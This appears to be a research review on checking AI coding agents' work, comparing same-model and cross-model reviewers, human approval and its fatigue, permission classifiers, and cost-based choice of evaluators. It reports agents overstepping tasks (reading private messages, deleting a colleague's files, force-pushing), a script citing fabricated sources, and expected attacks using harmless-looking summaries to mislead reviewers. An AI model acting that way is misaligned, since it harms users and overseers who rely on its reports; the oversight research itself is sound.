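By the original count, only 0.7% of the Claude verifier's tests and 2.3% of GPT-5.5's were wrong, but one wrong test can block a release. If each test has a 1% chance of being wrong, a suite of 50 has about a 39% chance of containing at least one wrong test. Most of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that the system could not encode. A person can settle such cases quickly if they see which tests the agent disputes and why.

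### Two reviews from the same model or from different ones

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, studied review without new tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and then planted five errors in each. The 150 errors included wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. Song ran 900 review sessions with Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used a program to match the models' findings to the planted errors.

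Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh context and 27.1% in the original conversation, while GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 24.0%. None of the other three scores differed significantly from Claude's score in a fresh context. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song's earlier report on the same Claude reviews, found a clear advantage for the fresh context, but its test used only the first of three runs.

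The fresh context therefore helped much less here than in Sion and April's experiment. Song gave both Claude reviews the same instructions, so the smaller benefit suggests that much of Sion and April's gain came from the extra testing work. But the fresh reviewer also lost sight of the original request, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

Song then compared pairs of reviews. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together matched 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews matched 64 (42.7%). On the 145 errors that allowed a comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair matched 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Using GPT-5.4 twice would therefore have gained roughly 10 of the 14 points that the mixed pair gained over two Claude reviews.

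The two reviewers in the mixed pair found partly different errors, but they had 35 in common, more than the roughly 24 expected from unrelated reviews. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

The best reviewer also depended on the type of work. These are F1 scores:

| Type of work | Claude, fresh context | GPT-5.4, same material | GPT-5.4, with the original request |
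|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 29.8% | 37.2% |
| Tutorials | 24.5% | 40.7% | 42.1% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 25.8% | 15.4% |

Claude did best on code, but every outside reviewer beat every Claude arrangement on the tutorials. Song did not test these differences for significance. On code, GPT-5.4 given the request found slightly more of the planted errors than Claude (40.0% against 36.7%), but a smaller share of its findings matched a planted error. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real defects that nobody planted.

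Song disclosed several problems with the data. In one run of same-conversation reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song excluded that run. Song also dropped 14 failed calls to outside models. The remaining Claude reviews have no raw output to check them against.

The matching program could credit a finding for naming the right line even if it described the wrong problem, and it could miss correct findings in English because it compared them with Korean descriptions. The main comparison of pairs also used the first run, in which Claude did unusually well. Other combinations of runs gave 45% to 57% for mixed pairs and 30% to 43% for pairs of Claude reviews. Mixed pairs plausibly do better than two Claude reviews, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

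### When the outside reviewer is weaker

An outside reviewer can also make good work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 programming problems, then review both sets of solutions in separate sessions. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected one.

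| Writer | Correct without review | After Claude's review | After GPT-5.5's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 that had failed but broke 13 that had worked. In one case it replaced a correct method for finding medians with a faulty one. A reviewer that could accept a program unchanged, or return a counterexample and leave the repair to the writer, would probably have broken fewer programs. GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so whether a model's review helps or harms can depend on which model wrote the draft.

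Because each model reviewed both writers' drafts, the results can roughly separate the effect of the reviewer's ability from the effect of using a different model. Claude was the better reviewer of both sets of drafts, by 8.6 points on its own and 5.2 on GPT-5.5's. If using a different model helped in itself, the two mixed pairs should beat the two same-model pairs on average, because each model writes once and reviews once in both groups. But the mixed pairs averaged 86.2% and the same-model pairs 87.9%, a difference of only 4 programs out of 232. In this experiment, the reviewer's ability mattered, but using a different model from the writer had no visible benefit.

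A small pilot in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) gives more support for review by a different model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and three models then reviewed its solutions. Flash-Lite itself rejected 85% of the wrong answers but also 35% of the right ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rejected 56% of the wrong answers and only 2% of the right ones.

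These two reviewers had almost the same Youden's J, 0.51 for Flash-Lite and 0.54 for gpt-oss-20b. After one revision, accuracy rose by 12 points with gpt-oss-20b's reviews and by 6 with Flash-Lite's, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. When revising, Flash-Lite ignored 15 of its 18 false alarms and changed a correct answer to a wrong one in the other 3, so they did less harm than they could have. A third reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B, could solve almost none of the problems. It rejected two solutions, and its reviews changed no final answers.

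### Planted errors and real mistakes

Planted errors are a poor test of whether a different model helps catch mistakes that the proposer and a reviewer using the same model would share. The proposer did not make these errors by misunderstanding the task, so the same model in a fresh context is not especially likely to repeat them. This may be why Sion and April found no benefit from changing the model.

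In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied models' own wrong answers on nine benchmarks. They also measured how much more often answers were right when a verifier had accepted them than when nobody had checked. This gain was largest when the verifier came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. Part of the gap arises because a strong model's own answers are already mostly right, which leaves less room for improvement. But verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when the answers resembled their own, as the studies of correlated errors would predict. The researchers tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and today's leading models may behave differently.

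In auditing agents' work, the advantage of using a different model may be limited to smaller problems. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) had agents install and configure professional software, then had either the same model or a different one audit the result. Across ten applications, both kinds of audit found every critical problem. The different model found an average of 2.1 more problems per application, most of them minor or moderate. In one case, a script's comments cited public health agencies as the source of its patient data. The same-model audit accepted the data as realistic, while the different model's audit identified it as made up.

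### Ability, information and difference

These results are easier to reconcile if we treat the reviewer's ability, the information it receives and its difference from the proposer as separate variables. Changing the model changes the reviewer's ability and how much it differs from the proposer. A fresh context changes the information it receives and stops the work from appearing as the reviewer's own.

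Extra information can help a verifier even when it uses the same model as the agent. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that such a verifier can compare several attempts, focus on one disputed claim, and look up evidence that the attempts never used. It can also help to withhold information, as Aggarwal and colleagues did when they had a separate model check whether an agent had finished its task. They hid the agent's reasoning from that model because seeing the reasoning biased its verdict.

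Whether to choose a more capable reviewer or one from a different model family depends on which errors reach the reviewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's agent produces 100 wrong fixes, of which 70 contain ordinary slips and 30 rest on a misreading of "retry" that models in the agent's family tend to share. A strong reviewer from the same family accepts 20% of the slips and 90% of the misreadings. A weaker reviewer from another family accepts 60% of the slips and 40% of the misreadings.

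| Errors that reach the reviewer | Missed by the strong relative | Missed by the weak outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 70 slips and 30 misreadings | 41 | 54 |
| 10 slips and 30 misreadings | 29 | 18 |

The strong related model is the better reviewer if the fixes haven't been tested. If earlier tests catch 60 of the slips, the weak unrelated model becomes the better reviewer. A strong unrelated model could be better than either.

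### An experiment that would separate them

Song calls for a factorial experiment that varies the proposer, the reviewer and the context independently. The shop could use four models, a stronger and a weaker one from each of two developers. Each model would write payment fixes and review fixes from all four, including its own, which gives 16 pairs. The shop would test each pair with the proposer's conversation visible or hidden, and with the full specification or only a summary, for 64 conditions.

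An outside model can read the conversation as a transcript, which neither October experiment included. Models treat their own earlier output differently, so each proposer should also review its work in the original conversation in a few extra sessions. All reviewers should have the same tools and token budget, and should only accept or reject fixes, so that differences in repair skill do not affect the result. The wrong fixes should be real mistakes that passed the earlier tests, mixed with correct fixes to measure false alarms.

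For any two models A and B, the benefit of difference is then

½ (m_AA + m_BB) − ½ (m_AB + m_BA)

where m_AB is the share of A's wrong fixes that B accepts. Each model appears once as proposer and once as reviewer on both sides of the subtraction. If one model is generally a better reviewer, or makes mistakes that are generally easier to spot, that advantage cancels out. A positive result means that the mixed pairs miss fewer errors. Comparing the same pair with the conversation visible and hidden gives the effect of the context, and the two versions of the specification give the effect of that information.

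The experiment would need many more errors than the October studies used. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the miss rate from 50% to 40%, it would need nearly 400 wrong fixes per condition, or fewer if every reviewer judges the same fixes.

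## Human sign-off

The shop could also have a person review the agent's work. A person may know what the shop wants without reading a specification, and is less likely than another model to share the agent's habits. How useful human sign-off is depends on what the person can see and how many other approvals they must give.

### Actions, plans, code changes and releases

An engineer could give approval at four points in the payment repair:

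| Approval of | What the engineer sees | What the engineer can judge | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single action | A command, such as `python3 refund.py --live` | Whether the task calls for this kind of action | What the script does and which records it changes |
| A plan | A short description, such as "keep a list of identifiers for each login session and reject repeats" | Whether the agent has understood the requirement | Whether the code will follow the plan |
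| A code change | The edited lines, the tests and their results | Whether the new code looks correct and fits the project | Code that the agent did not edit, such as the phone app's |
| A release | Test results, known gaps and a way to undo the release | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Most of the individual edits |

The misreading of "retry" is easiest to catch in the plan, where an engineer who knows that customers sometimes log in again before retrying can reject the session list in one sentence. In the code change, the same engineer would have to notice that a few correct-looking lines store the identifiers in the wrong place.

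Human sign-off can also let a person change an action instead of only approving or rejecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a person can either confirm an action or take back control and change its details before it runs.

### How often people block a dangerous command

When its automatic mode is off, Claude Code asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

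Neither figure measures how many mistakes people catch. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all commands. Users may also reject a sound plan because they want something different. Measuring detection requires commands known to be dangerous.

Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action.

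| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading new ones. Part of the drop could instead be because the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly those who clicked quickly from the start.

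Anthropic makes the classifier and published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers weren't risking their own code, so an engineer responsible for a live payment database would probably read more carefully, but would have to be far more careful to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so different kinds of work may explain some of the difference.

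People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who approved or denied each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

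The conditions were easier than in Anthropic's study. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, supervision was the participants' only job, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the task. So 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention. Even under these easier conditions, people approved four in ten of the actions that nobody had requested.

### Where the classifier goes wrong

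The 89% figure comes from clearly dangerous commands. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, Anthropic reported testing the classifier on real actions by its employees' agents. The classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and allowed 17% of risky ones. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found far more misses in an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and attributed the difference to the type of task.

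In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the history of shared code.

Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who carefully review every action. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Auto mode's classifier is therefore a better choice than a person who clicks through prompts, but the study of paid testers does not show that it is better than an attentive expert.

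### Habituation in code review

People reviewing a code change usually have more time to read than people answering a permission prompt. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether reviewers still become less careful with practice. They studied 11,429 reviews written over seven months in 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents in popular open-source projects.

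The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Between the halves, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews contained only comments. Comments on specific lines became 22% less common between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so.

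The agents may have improved. All four main agents in the study received updates in 2025, and better code would justify more approvals, fewer requests for changes and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

The typical pull request did not get smaller, so smaller changes cannot explain the extra approvals. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers did not become more lenient about everything. But approvals of agent-written code would also rise if the agents improved and reviewers kept the same standards.

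Two other checks are stronger evidence for habituation. When the researchers modelled each reviewer's decisions separately, approval rose with the number of agent pull requests the person had reviewed, and hardly at all with the date. If better agents were the cause, the date should have mattered more. Among reviewers who handled pull requests from several agents, approval also rose by about 9 to 10 points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin.

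Both checks have weaknesses. Reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate when the typical reviewer wrote only 17 reviews. The comparison across agents used only 75 reviewer-agent pairs. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, which would improve the code they received even if they reviewed it just as carefully.

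Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation but acknowledge that they did not directly measure the code's quality. In their data, reviewers approved more and commented less, which may or may not mean that they missed more defects. Researchers could test this by giving new and experienced reviewers the same changes, some with known defects.

### When output grows faster than review

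Reviewers may also pay less attention because they have more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

The company didn't reach the goal until the tenth month. By then the number of pull requests had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many as before.

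| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments per month but approved twice as many changes without comment as before. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but reviewers had less time for each change.

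The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work did not rise, and after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. For example, if the shop's new code charged some customers twice without anyone noticing, the change would not be reversed.

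Open-source reviewers report similar pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

However, low review rates are not always due to AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same collection of pull requests as Yu and colleagues, reports that 61% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review and only 16% showed any human participation. But in projects that received both agent and human pull requests, people visibly took part in about 30% of the agent ones and 31% of the human ones.

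*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. AI-written pull requests usually had a lower human review rate, by a median of 8.1 points, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap.

Duma and colleagues found that 28% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check. These comments may not be evaluations, so a team that counts comments could overestimate how much review its code gets.

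### What people still add

People often know things about a task that they never wrote down. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but did not mention being allowed to delete only their own. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved the action.

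In the study, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools. Stronger checking models did not reliably help. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers went from approving 67–92% of forbidden actions, depending on the product, to approving 8–26%. They also blocked fewer permitted actions.

The rules also helped the agents, which proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the rules included. These rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete, whereas a real user would probably forget some. Still, the result suggests that people can help more by stating what they want at the start than by judging each action later.

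People may also share fewer of the agent's mistakes than another model would. Kohli estimated that the effective number of judges in a human panel was about twice that in the nine-model panel, though this estimate is probably too generous to people. In METR's study, maintainers found reasons to reject about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

But this difference matters only if the person looks closely. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of them, so as a second check after the classifier they would have had a conditional miss rate of 95%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were probably less obviously dangerous, and so harder for people to catch too.

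Help from a model can make a person's review less independent. People tend to accept an automated recommendation without checking it properly (automation bias). A model's comments can also direct attention to the wrong places. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The shop's engineer could examine a change before reading the model's comments, so that the comments do not determine what gets attention.

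Finally, a person can take responsibility. The shop's finance manager can decide which risks to accept, then explain and answer for that decision later. Some laws also require a person to oversee certain systems. But responsibility does not make a review accurate. Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control under all three approval designs, including the one that let the most unrequested actions through. If the shop makes an engineer responsible for more changes than anyone could read, the engineer will be accountable for changes they have not properly reviewed.

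### Fewer and larger decisions

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to request approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that requests approval five times a day with one that requests it five hundred times. The second system submits more actions for review, but its reviewer may be too tired to notice a dangerous one. This argument is based on a model of fatigue, not an experiment with people.

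Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Yet fewer prompts do not always lead to better decisions. In one of Yan's groups, a model handled the routine actions, so participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18. The 10 included all seven actions that went beyond the task. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the 59.6% blocked by the group that saw every action. A session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to matter, since the lowest detection rate in Anthropic's study came after 50 prompts.

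A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Overall, the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group asked about every action.

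A rule therefore protects people only if it decides the outcome without needing someone's approval. For example, the shop could forbid the agent to issue any refund above a certain amount and have a program enforce the limit. A rule that requires the agent to ask before issuing refunds still depends on whoever answers the prompt.

People may pay more attention to larger decisions. They rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they engage with them, although Anthropic did not measure how many bad plans they approved. Experienced users also seem to supervise at a higher level. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic's usage data suggest that these users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often.

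For the payment repair, a sandbox and a classifier could handle routine commands. The engineer would approve the plan, the release and any action the shop cannot undo.

### Showing effects instead of commands

People cannot make a good decision if the approval prompt doesn't show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including security weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Weak human review contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, with some cases having both problems.

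For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Reading the prompt carefully does not help, because the prompt does not show that code. These reports cannot show how common such failures are, since people rarely report a session that went well.

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that shows users the effects of an agent's actions instead. The agent works on a staged version of the files, so the originals stay unchanged until the user accepts the result. After each command, the agent can inspect which files changed and undo mistakes. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes together. The system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak.

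In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked appropriate to the agent but remained staged, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the ordinary setup and needed less input from users. These results show that the system preserves the chance to catch a mistake, but they don't measure how often people reviewing the final list would catch one.

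A staged filesystem cannot reverse a payment that has already reached the card company. For the refund script, the shop would need a trial run that calculates the refunds without sending them. The prompt could then show, for example, "refund 212 payments to 198 customers, 14 of whom will receive two refunds". An engineer would probably question the double refunds, but would have no reason to if shown only the command.

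### Planted test errors

The shop can measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes by occasionally planting one. Anthropic's experiment shows a safe way to do this for commands, since approving the false prompt had no effect. For code, the shop could add a faulty change to the review queue and block it from release.

Planting mistakes lets the shop estimate how many mistakes its reviewers miss, which it can't do from an approval rate. The estimate needs a reasonable number of tests. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted mistakes, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. The planted mistakes should also resemble the ones that reach reviewers in practice, because someone who spots a command that deletes a database may still miss an identifier stored in the wrong place.

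Anthropic used the planted commands only to measure detection, so its study does not show whether regular tests make people more careful. Such tests could also annoy reviewers or use up attention that real changes need. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check some changes after one reviewer has approved many in a row. Neither measure gives reviewers fake changes to review, but the researchers did not test either one.

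### Reviewing evidence instead of every line

An engineer who cannot read every line could review evidence that the change meets its requirements. For the payment fix, the evidence could be one page listing each kind of retry tested, the number of charges in the shop's database and the card company's records, and the untested cases. If retries after a new login are missing from the list, the engineer can ask for that test without reading the server code.

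Sion and April's Verification Contract works similarly, but they did not test it with human approvers. The best support for this kind of review is indirect. People appear to engage more with plans than with commands, and permission checkers make fewer mistakes when somebody has stated the rules.

If the agent writes the page, it may leave out the same case that it left out of its tests, so a separate program should produce the results and link to the underlying records. An agent can also mislead a reviewer deliberately with a persuasive summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit automation bias. Before opening the page, the engineer could list the cases that need testing. Comparing that list with the cases on the page could guard against both problems.

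Some defects, such as the bypassed warning function in the FrontierCode example, are visible only in the code, so someone who knows the project still needs to read the parts that other developers will build on.

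## Choosing an evaluator by risk

An engineer's review can cost hundreds of times as much as a test run, so a team cannot examine every change equally closely. Whether a review is worth paying for depends on how many errors it would catch and how much harm those errors would otherwise cause.

### The expected-loss rule

An evaluator is worth adding when the average loss it prevents exceeds its cost, including the cost of false alarms and delay:

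q × (1 − m) × L > c + a × F + D

On the left, q is the chance that a piece of work is still wrong when it reaches the evaluator, and m is the conditional miss rate, so q × (1 − m) is the chance that the evaluator catches an error. L is the extra loss from letting an error through instead of fixing it now. On the right, c is the cost of running the evaluator, a is the chance of a false alarm, F is the cost of dealing with one, and D is the cost of waiting for the verdict.

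This example uses invented numbers and assumes no false alarms or delay. Suppose 5% of the agent's payment fixes are wrong. Tests cost $0.10 per fix and miss half of the errors. A model grader adds $1 per fix and misses 60% of the errors that get past the tests. An engineer adds $40 per fix and misses 30% of the errors that get past both.

| Evaluators | Errors left | Expected cost per fix | Last evaluator pays if L is above |
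|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.05L | |
| Tests | 2.5% | 0.10 + 0.025L | $4 |
| Tests and grader | 1.5% | 1.10 + 0.015L | $100 |
| Tests, grader and engineer | 0.45% | 41.10 + 0.0045L | about $3,800 |

The grader costs $1 per fix and catches an error in 1% of fixes, so it is worth using when an undetected error costs more than $100. The engineer costs $40 per fix and catches an error in 1.05% of fixes, so adding one is worthwhile when an undetected error costs more than about $3,800. If an undetected error costs $1,000, the best choice is tests and a grader, at an expected cost of $16.10 per fix. Adding the engineer would raise that to $45.60.

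Suppose the engineer also assumes that a customer retries within one login session, and so misses 90% of the errors that get past the grader. The review then catches an error in 0.15% of fixes, and the threshold rises to about $26,700. A miss rate that high is possible. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the paid testers approved 95% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed.

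### What makes an error expensive

The loss L depends on how much harm the error does, whether anyone can undo it, how soon someone would notice it, and how many later steps would build on it.

Suppose the session bug double-charges ten customers a day, and each double charge costs the shop $30 in fees and support. If the shop finds the bug within a day, it loses $300, which justifies the grader but not the engineer's review. If the shop takes a month to find it, the loss is $9,000, which justifies the review as well.

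Later work can also increase the loss, even when the bug is found quickly. An agent might make twenty more changes on top of the faulty code in a single day. If each costs $200 to rework, the loss rises from $300 to $4,300.

Some errors are reversible, such as a double charge that the shop can refund, but a leaked password is not. When an action is reversible, a backup or a quick way to restore the old version may reduce the expected loss more cheaply than another evaluator would.

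Estimates of L will be rough, but the thresholds in the example are far enough apart that an estimate within a factor of two or three of the true value will often lead to the same choice. The rule works less well for losses the shop could not survive, because it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $10,000, although only the first might close the business. When an action risks such a loss, the shop should pay for more checking than it would under the rule, or not let the agent take the action at all.

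### False alarms and delay

Suppose the grader rejects 8% of correct fixes, and each false alarm costs $10 in needless repairs. False alarms then add about $0.78 per fix and raise the grader's threshold for L from $100 to $178. For a grader that rejects half of the correct fixes, as the strictest reviewers in BOBA-Bench did, the threshold would be about $590.

Waiting for a review can cost more than the review. If the double charges are already costing $300 a day and the engineer needs a day to get to the fix, the review effectively costs $340, and its threshold rises to about $32,400. The shop could instead release the fix after the automatic checks and have the engineer review it later that day, if it can restore the old version quickly.

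The same arithmetic applies to removing a check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) defines a break-even defect cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. A change that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

Lijo applied this to a published experiment in which consultants worked on a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes on average and got 60.0% of their answers right. Those without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes and got 84.5% right. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

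### How much checking is worthwhile

A reviewer also has to decide how long to look. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who spends V minutes on work that contains an error finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. The review time that minimises total cost is

V = κ × ln(q / q₀), with q₀ = κ / L

where L is now in minutes. If q is below q₀, checking is not worth the time.

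Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair now, and 600 minutes to deal with later. L is then 590 minutes and q₀ is 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on work with a 10% error rate and about 9 minutes on work with a 5% error rate. In both cases, 0.85% of the work still contains an error after review. A better agent therefore shortens the review but doesn't reduce the errors that get through, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and the reviewer can stop checking. If the stakes stay the same, the shop can reduce the errors that get through only by making errors quicker to find, for example by having the agent link each claim to its evidence.

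This result depends on the assumed search curve and holds only approximately if the reviewer stops at the first error. It also requires a good estimate of the error rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, the shop would need about 350 consecutive audits without an error.

### The reviewer-effort experiment

Lijo tested part of this model in October 2026, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. It checked short briefs containing nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Each brief had either no error or one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure.

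In the prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error lost 10 hours. A full check of nine lookups took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average whenever more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer's effort broadly followed this arithmetic. At 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it always checked every line. It almost never made a partial check, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

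In the main test, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but the prompt gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of all briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer made at least one lookup in every review and let no errors through. Based on the time values in the prompt, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes per brief in missed errors.

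Reviewers missed errors only when they never looked at a line that would have exposed the mistake. Warning them to treat the stated rate as unverified had little effect. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the rate unverified without checking anything.

The experiment covered one reviewer model, one kind of task and planted errors, so the percentages may not carry over to code review. It still suggests that the shop should not let claims about the agent's reliability determine how thoroughly a reviewer checks the work. The harness can instead require a fixed set of checks, such as a retry after a new login.

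Lijo also found a case where review was a waste. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote briefs and Sonnet checked every line, but there was nothing to correct. This arrangement cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. At those prices, 67 clean audits were enough to justify skipping the review, and Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

### Escalation from cheap judges to expensive ones

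The shop can also use different evaluators for different fixes. In escalation, a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger model or a person.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to set the confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee. Their judges compared two responses and picked the better one. The guarantee is

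P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where λ is the confidence threshold and α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement. The method chooses λ from a sample that people have labelled, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample.

Suppose the shop's engineers label 500 fixes. A program starts with a very high confidence threshold, counts how often the engineers disagree with the judge on fixes above it, and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step until the upper limit reaches α. If the judge's confidence is above the threshold on 300 fixes and the engineers disagree with it on 15 of them, the observed rate is 5%, but with δ at 10% the upper limit is about 7%.

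The method works with any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves more cases to escalate. Judges tend to be overconfident when asked directly, so Jung and colleagues prompted each judge several times with examples of different people's preferences and treated disagreement among its verdicts as low confidence.

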